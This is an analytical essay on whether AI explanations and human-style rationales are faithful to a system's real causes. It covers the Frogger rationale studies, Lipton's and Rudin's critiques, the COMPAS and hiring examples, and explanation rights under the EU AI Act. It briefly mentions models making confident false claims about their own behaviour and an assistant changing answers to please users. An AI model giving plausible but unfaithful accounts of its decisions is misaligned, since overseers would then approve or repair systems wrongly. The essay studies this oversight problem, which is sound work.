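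*Would this change your answer?* reports a worse result for explanations of odd behaviour and mistakes on open-ended prompts. Training helped weak observers predict the model but made strong observers less accurate, because the trained models made confident, specific claims about what would change their output, many of which were wrong.

Natural causes may also take too long to describe. A complete account would have to cover what the agent does in every possible case, and *n* yes-or-no facts produce 2ⁿ cases. Five facts produce 32, and the 49 squares of the Frogger window, each with or without a car, produce about 563 trillion. The length of a complete explanation depends on the agent. "I step up whatever is in the lane" fully describes agent B, but an agent that weighs every car against every other cannot be summarized this way. Sun describes all explanations as simplified approximations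 for this reason, and proposes methods meant to keep them both faithful and concise.

Training can make explanations shorter or longer. In the study by Cheah and colleagues, they became shorter, since saying less reduces the risk of naming something that had no effect. The researchers worry that this removes context people need. In one comparison by Hase and Potts, reinforcement learning alone lengthened the average reasoning from 137 words to 187, while having the model rewrite its unfaithful reasoning left the length almost unchanged. Pres and colleagues raise the possibility that rewarding consistency steers a model away from strategies that work well but are hard to put into words.

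### What people think of these explanations

The Frogger researchers assumed that an accurate account would often be less accessible than a human-style rationale. The training studies could have tested this by asking people how satisfying the explanations were, but they did not. Plunkett and colleagues, Li and colleagues, Pres and colleagues, and Hase and Potts report no such ratings among their main results. Cheah and colleagues say they left out plausibility and human preference, and Zhou and colleagues leave a user study to future work. The people involved in these studies mostly checked the verdicts of language models acting as judges. The supposed conflict between satisfaction and causal accuracy therefore remains untested for explanations trained on measured causes.

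Some indirect evidence suggests that user satisfaction and causal accuracy need not conflict. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked models to explain a prediction by making a small edit to the text that would reverse it. Larger models' edits succeeded more often and overlapped more with the reasons people had given. However, this overlap does not measure satisfaction, and larger models may simply decide more as people do. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) used both people and language models as observers, so experiments with human readers are feasible.

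A rating study would have to separate people's opinion of an explanation from their opinion of the behaviour it reveals. People would probably dislike hearing that a robot steps forward regardless of what is in its way, or that an assistant changed its answer to please them. A low rating might then mean either that the explanation was unclear or that people disliked the behaviour it described.

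## Whether rationales mislead the people who oversee AI systems

An *overseer* is someone who approves a system's decisions, stops them when necessary or repairs the system. A human-style rationale could satisfy an overseer while naming the wrong cause. If a robot steps forward regardless of what is in its way, its overseer needs to know that, even if people dislike the accurate explanation.

Lipton's 2016 paper, which described a Frogger-type system before the Frogger papers appeared, warns against uncritically embracing after-the-fact explanations, especially when developers optimise them to "placate subjective demands". The developers might then, deliberately or not, produce "misleading but plausible explanations". Lipton adds that people already do this. According to the journalists and social scientists he refers to, colleges often attribute admissions decisions to virtues such as leadership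 or originality in ways that disguise racial or gender discrimination. He worries that software would do the same at scale.

Combined with later work, his warning gives an argument with four premises and a conclusion:

1. Overseers act on explanations.
2. They judge explanations largely by how plausible they are.
3. Developers build rationale generators to be plausible.
4. A plausible rationale need not name what caused the decision.
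5. So overseers who rely on rationales will sometimes approve a system they should have stopped, or repair the wrong part of it.

Lipton supplies the third and fourth premises. Ehsan and colleagues assumed the first in their Frogger project, writing in 2017 that operators would use explanations to decide whether to try again, retrain the agent or report a bug. Jacovi and Goldberg's example of a judge who assumes a plausible explanation describes a program's actual reasoning combines all four premises.

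### What overseers do with an explanation

Nobody in the Frogger studies had to act on a rationale, so those studies support the first premise only indirectly. The StarCraft and highway studies found no significant effect of explanations on trust, but people can give the same trust rating and still behave differently. In the exam study by Palod and colleagues, people accepted both right and wrong answers more often when the explanations were one-sided. *Monetizing Explainable AI* (2023) cites research from 2022 in which merely adding explanations made people trust AI-based decisions more and see them as fairer. Explanations therefore seem to affect some decisions, though the size of the effect is uncertain.

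Whether a rationale misleads an overseer probably also depends on what else the overseer can consult. Ehsan and Riedl noted in 2020 that an engineer and a passenger need different explanations from a self-driving car. An engineer who doubts a rationale can check the car's records or run the car again on the same stretch of road. A passenger has only the rationale, and is therefore more likely to rely on it, but can do less damage by repairing the wrong thing.

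The second premise applies even to experts. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that a doctor would recognise flawed reasoning where technical terms might convince a layperson. But the doctor can only tell whether a reason is medically sound, not whether the program used it.

Lipton illustrates the danger with an example from a 2015 paper by Caruana and colleagues. A model that predicted the risk of dying from pneumonia gave patients a lower risk if they also had asthma. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals had treated those patients more aggressively. But a hospital that used the model to decide who needed urgent care would have given asthma patients less of the treatment that had lowered their risk.

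Suppose someone had added a rationale generator trained on doctors' explanations. For a patient with asthma and a low predicted risk, it might have listed the patient's age and normal blood pressure. Both could be true and are reasons a doctor might give. It would have been very unlikely to generate the claim that asthma protects people from dying of pneumonia, because doctors don't say that. Yet this is the one reason that would have alarmed an expert. Without seeing it, the expert might have approved the model *because* its rationales were medically sound.

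People also trust explanations that are not plausible. In the robot study discussed in *Explainability Pitfalls* (Ehsan and Riedl, 2021), participants trusted rows of unlabelled Q-values that most of them could not interpret. Some of the AI students thought they could act on the numbers later, for instance to diagnose a fault. Ehsan and Riedl argue that the numbers would not have helped the students find the cause of a failure, because Q-values show which action the agent rates highest but not why.

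They call such an effect an *explainability pitfall*, in which an explanation unintentionally harms its users, for example by giving them misplaced trust. A *dark pattern*, by contrast, is designed to trick people. A pitfall can become a dark pattern, for example if a company that knows people trust numbers displays manipulated ones.

Ehsan and Riedl had both worked on the Frogger rationales, but here they describe people placing unwarranted trust in the numbers, the only remarks in the study that came from the agent's own values. Their paper shows that the second premise is too narrow, and that replacing a rationale with something causally accurate would not be enough to prevent misplaced trust. It is not evidence that rationales mislead people, although a misleading rationale would fit their definition.

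### How rationale generators come to be plausible

The Frogger generator learned only to reproduce players' sentences, and people rated the results afterwards. But other players find such sentences plausible, so imitating them has much the same effect as training on the ratings.

In 2019, Ehsan and colleagues wrote that "user perceptions of our system's rationales directly influence the design" of their technique. They suggested, for example, a companion robot with two rationale generators. The robot would normally use the focused view, which provides short, simple rationales. It would switch to the complete view, or a hybrid of the two, after it failed or did something unexpected, because most participants preferred the complete view in those cases.

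Overseers most need to know the cause when an agent fails, but this design would then switch to the generator that can cite things the agent had no information about. Without intending to mislead anyone, the group asked people what they preferred and proposed to give it to them. Lipton had warned about roughly this process.

### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin objects to a broader class of explanations, those produced by building a second model to explain a black box. She recommends using a model that people can understand instead, at least where a mistake could harm someone's health or take away their freedom.

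An explanation of a complicated model must leave something out, but what remains can still be true. "A car in the lane would have stopped me" is true of agent A, the invented agent that avoids cars, even though it omits nearly everything in A's table of Q-values. Rudin writes that "Explanations must be wrong" because an explanation that matched the original model completely would make the original unnecessary, but this shows only that explanations must be incomplete.

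Rudin's more damaging point is that two models can make nearly the same predictions from different information. COMPAS is a commercial program that American courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica approximated it with a simpler model that used race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race too. Rudin objects that age and criminal history are correlated with race, so a model that uses race can closely imitate one that doesn't. She thinks COMPAS may depend on race only through those correlations. If so, an overseer couldn't repair it by deleting a race variable, because it wouldn't have one.

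An approximation like ProPublica's can be compared with the original by counting how often their predictions agree. A Frogger rationale generator can't be checked this way because it receives the agent's move as input instead of predicting it. That input is also the only reason its sentences nearly always fit the move.

A human-style rationale could also mislead a court about what a COMPAS score covers. The score ignores the seriousness of the current offence, which judges are supposed to weigh separately, and Rudin suspects that many judges do not know this. A generator trained on judges' remarks would probably mention the offence, since judges often do. A judge who believed the rationale might then assume that the score already covered the offence and give it no further weight.

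Rationales can also hide errors in the data. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, and Rudin calculates that if people mistype 1% of the entries, more than half of the forms will contain an error. For 130 independent entries, the figure is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or about 73%. A rationale based on the correct case file could sound sensible even if the score came from a mistyped age.

Rudin also describes a simple way to expose an empty explanation. *Saliency maps* highlight the parts of an image that matter most to a network's output. For one picture of a dog, the map for "Siberian husky" looks almost the same as the map for "flute". Researchers who publish only the map for the correct answer hide this problem. One could test a rationale generator the same way, by asking it to explain a move the agent had rejected. The 2017 network trained on every possible move, including foolish ones, so it would have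 produced a rationale for either move. An overseer who saw both rationales would be less likely to treat either as a diagnosis.

### When the human reason is wrong

The best reply to the fourth premise is that human reasons are often right about a competent agent, because the agent has to respond to the same cars as a human player. Rationales are therefore a reasonable guide on average, but overseers look mostly at failures and surprises, where a human reason is least likely to fit.

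Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of an agent's moves are failures, and that its rationales give the real cause of 30% of the failures and 90% of the other moves. The rationales are then right for 87% of all moves, but an overseer who reads them only after failures gets the wrong cause 70% of the time. No study has measured these rates for the Frogger system, so the argument supports the conclusion that rationales sometimes mislead overseers, but not an estimate of how often.

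### Two participants' plans

People might use a rationale to correct an AI system's reasoning. In the 2019 Frogger study, participant P8 preferred the complete-view style for a robot that had made a mistake, because it would give a better sense of the steps that led to the mistake. P8 could then "fix a problem within that reasoning" and avoid future mistakes.

Suppose P8 is responsible for agent B, the invented agent whose flawed reward gives one point for every step up, and B steps under a car. A generator that has learned from players might produce "I thought I could get across before the car came" (also invented), since players who step under cars have often misjudged the speed. P8 would reasonably conclude that the agent needs more practice with fast traffic. But B would still step up after any amount of practice, because each step up would still earn a point. The rationale is independent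 of the policy, so it couldn't reveal that the problem is in the reward.

If P8 tested the retrained agent, they would soon discover the mistake and would have lost only time. The danger is greater when failures are rare or hard to reproduce, because a useless repair can appear to work for a long time.

Another participant, P31, wanted to know what the agent was planning, in order to "catch mistakes earlier before it makes them". The Frogger generator produces each rationale after the move, but complete-view rationales often also mention later moves. In one, the frog is going to jump off if the log drifts to the right of the screen. This sounds like a forecast, and P31 might watch the log to see whether the frog jumps in time.

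A Q-learning agent has no such plan. When the log drifts, the agent will take whichever action has the highest value in the new state. The forecast is based on what players tended to say they would do next, so it will be right when the agent happens to behave like them. P31 would do better to run the agent in a copy of the game and see what it does when the log drifts. That would show the mistake before it happened in the real game, without a rationale.

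Ehsan and colleagues report both remarks as reasons for preferring the complete view, and suggest that a mental model of the agent could help people take preventative care. They do not connect this suggestion with their own statement that rationales need not reveal how an agent decided. Another participant also hoped for "diagnostic information". People apparently wanted to use the rationales to learn how the agent decided, which is the use the disclaimer rules out.

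### The case for giving reasons anyway

The Frogger group offered rationales for rapport and speed, not as a complete diagnostic tool, and said other methods could supplement them. This trade-off is reasonable for a game or a companion robot, but less so for search and rescue, which the 2017 paper gives as an example of work where a non-expert needs confidence in a robot.

In practice, someone also has to realise that the supplement is needed. A rationale that sounds wrong might prompt the overseer to ask for a deeper explanation, but a satisfying one gives them no reason to. People are therefore least likely to request a supplement when it would help most.

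A more ambitious defence compares machines with people. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) worry that we hold automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard because we overestimate how transparent human decisions are. Judges and officials give short reasons that justify their decisions but don't reveal the mental processes behind them. Zerilli and colleagues think explanations of automated decisions should aim for the same level, and that longer, more technical ones may not help anyone.

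Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, rejects the argument that opaque AI is at least as transparent as a human decision-maker, so the demand for more transparency is mistaken. Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, also disagree with that conclusion and describe two kinds of situation in which algorithms should meet a higher standard than people.

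Even if the comparison is fair, it mainly concerns how much detail an explanation needs. A reason as short as any a player might give, such as "I would have stepped up anyway," can still be true or false.

But the comparison is partly right. A judge's stated reasons matter even if they were not what led to the decision, because a higher court can examine them and overturn the decision if they are bad. A rationale could be useful in the same way. If the lane really is clear, stepping up is a good move, whatever caused it, so an overseer who only has to approve that move can do so by checking the lane. That check is not enough to approve the agent, because a good reason for one of agent B's moves does not make its next move safe.

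Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022), in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, defend explanations that give reasons as a way to help the person in charge take responsibility for a decision. Their example is Herbert, a human-resources manager, and April, a Black woman who applies for a management job. If a fully automated system ranks April last because of her race and gender, there may be nobody to blame for rejecting her. Baum and colleagues call this a *responsibility gap*, a term they take from Matthias. They argue that a person such as Herbert should often make the final decision, and can be responsible for it only if an explanation of the system's recommendation is available. They think explanations that give reasons are especially suitable, and examine whether and how AI systems could be made to provide them.

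It is critical that a rationale match the actual cause of the decision. Suppose the system gives April a low rank because of her race, while a separate generator explains that she has little management experience. Herbert checks her application, finds that this is true and rejects her. He knows that he is rejecting April but not that he is helping to discriminate against her. Baum and colleagues allow that someone could be responsible for the rejection but not for the discrimination. The rationale would then hide the part of the responsibility gap that remains.

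Herbert checked the stated reason, but this would not have revealed the problem, because the reason was accurate about April. He might have found the problem by comparing her with applicants who had equally little experience but ranked higher. That comparison tests the system's behaviour and doesn't require the rationale.

The psychologist Fiery Cushman offers a different defence of human rationalization in *Rationalization is rational* (2020). He argues that people who invent reasons for what they have done often go on to adopt them. Habits, instincts and social norms can contain useful information that a person has never put into words. Inventing a reason for a habitual action can turn some of this information into beliefs and desires that improve later decisions. To take an invented example, someone who has always avoided a certain street might decide that it must be dangerous and take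 care there in future.

If this is correct, a made-up reason can become a real one. A person who says "I waited because a car was coming" may be more likely to wait for that reason next time. But this requires the explanation to feed back into whatever makes the next decision. In the Frogger systems, the generator's sentence goes to the audience and never returns to the agent, so producing careful rationales would not make agent B more careful. Feedback is possible in a language model that reads its own reasoning before it answers, or in one whose developers train its behaviour to match its explanations.

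### Explanations that people can safely act on

In July 2026, Herrewijnen and colleagues proposed keeping the readable form of these explanations but changing the source of their content. A language model would put into words the result of another method that is faithful but hard to understand. Because the model might omit or invent causes, they recommend restricting what it can write and checking its text against the original result. Without such safeguards, they warn, a fluent but unfaithful explanation may be worse than none when the stakes are high. They also consider self-explanations alone insufficient for systems that make high-stakes decisions without human supervision.

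Ehsan and Riedl want explanations to make people think before accepting them. One of their suggestions is to prompt users with "what if" questions. For agent B, an overseer might ask what would happen if a car were in the lane. The question would work well if the system answered by adding the car and running the agent, because the overseer would then see B step under the car. If a rationale generator answered instead, the overseer would probably learn only what a player would have done.

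The 2019 Frogger system did not let users challenge a rationale. Ehsan and colleagues considered later letting users reject a rationale or ask for another, and noted that such options had increased user satisfaction elsewhere. But in Frogger, a second rationale would come from the same generator and would not change the agent. Lipton's standard for contesting a decision is more demanding. He argues that an explanation should make falsifiable claims, and that there should be a way to change the decision if those claims are shown to be false.

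Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives some people a right to an explanation when an organisation bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, including ones used in hiring. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on the person, and the person must believe it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it, and the law allows some exceptions.

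April could use this right against Herbert's company. To explain the system's role, the company might have to say little more than that the system ranked her last and Herbert followed its advice. Explaining the main elements of the decision would be harder. If the ranking determined the decision, even a clear explanation would misstate those elements if it cited her experience and left out the effect of her race. Article 86 does not prescribe a test for detecting such a misstatement. Lipton, discussing an earlier European proposal, had asked how anyone could prove an explanation "correct and not merely appeasing", and April would face the same question.
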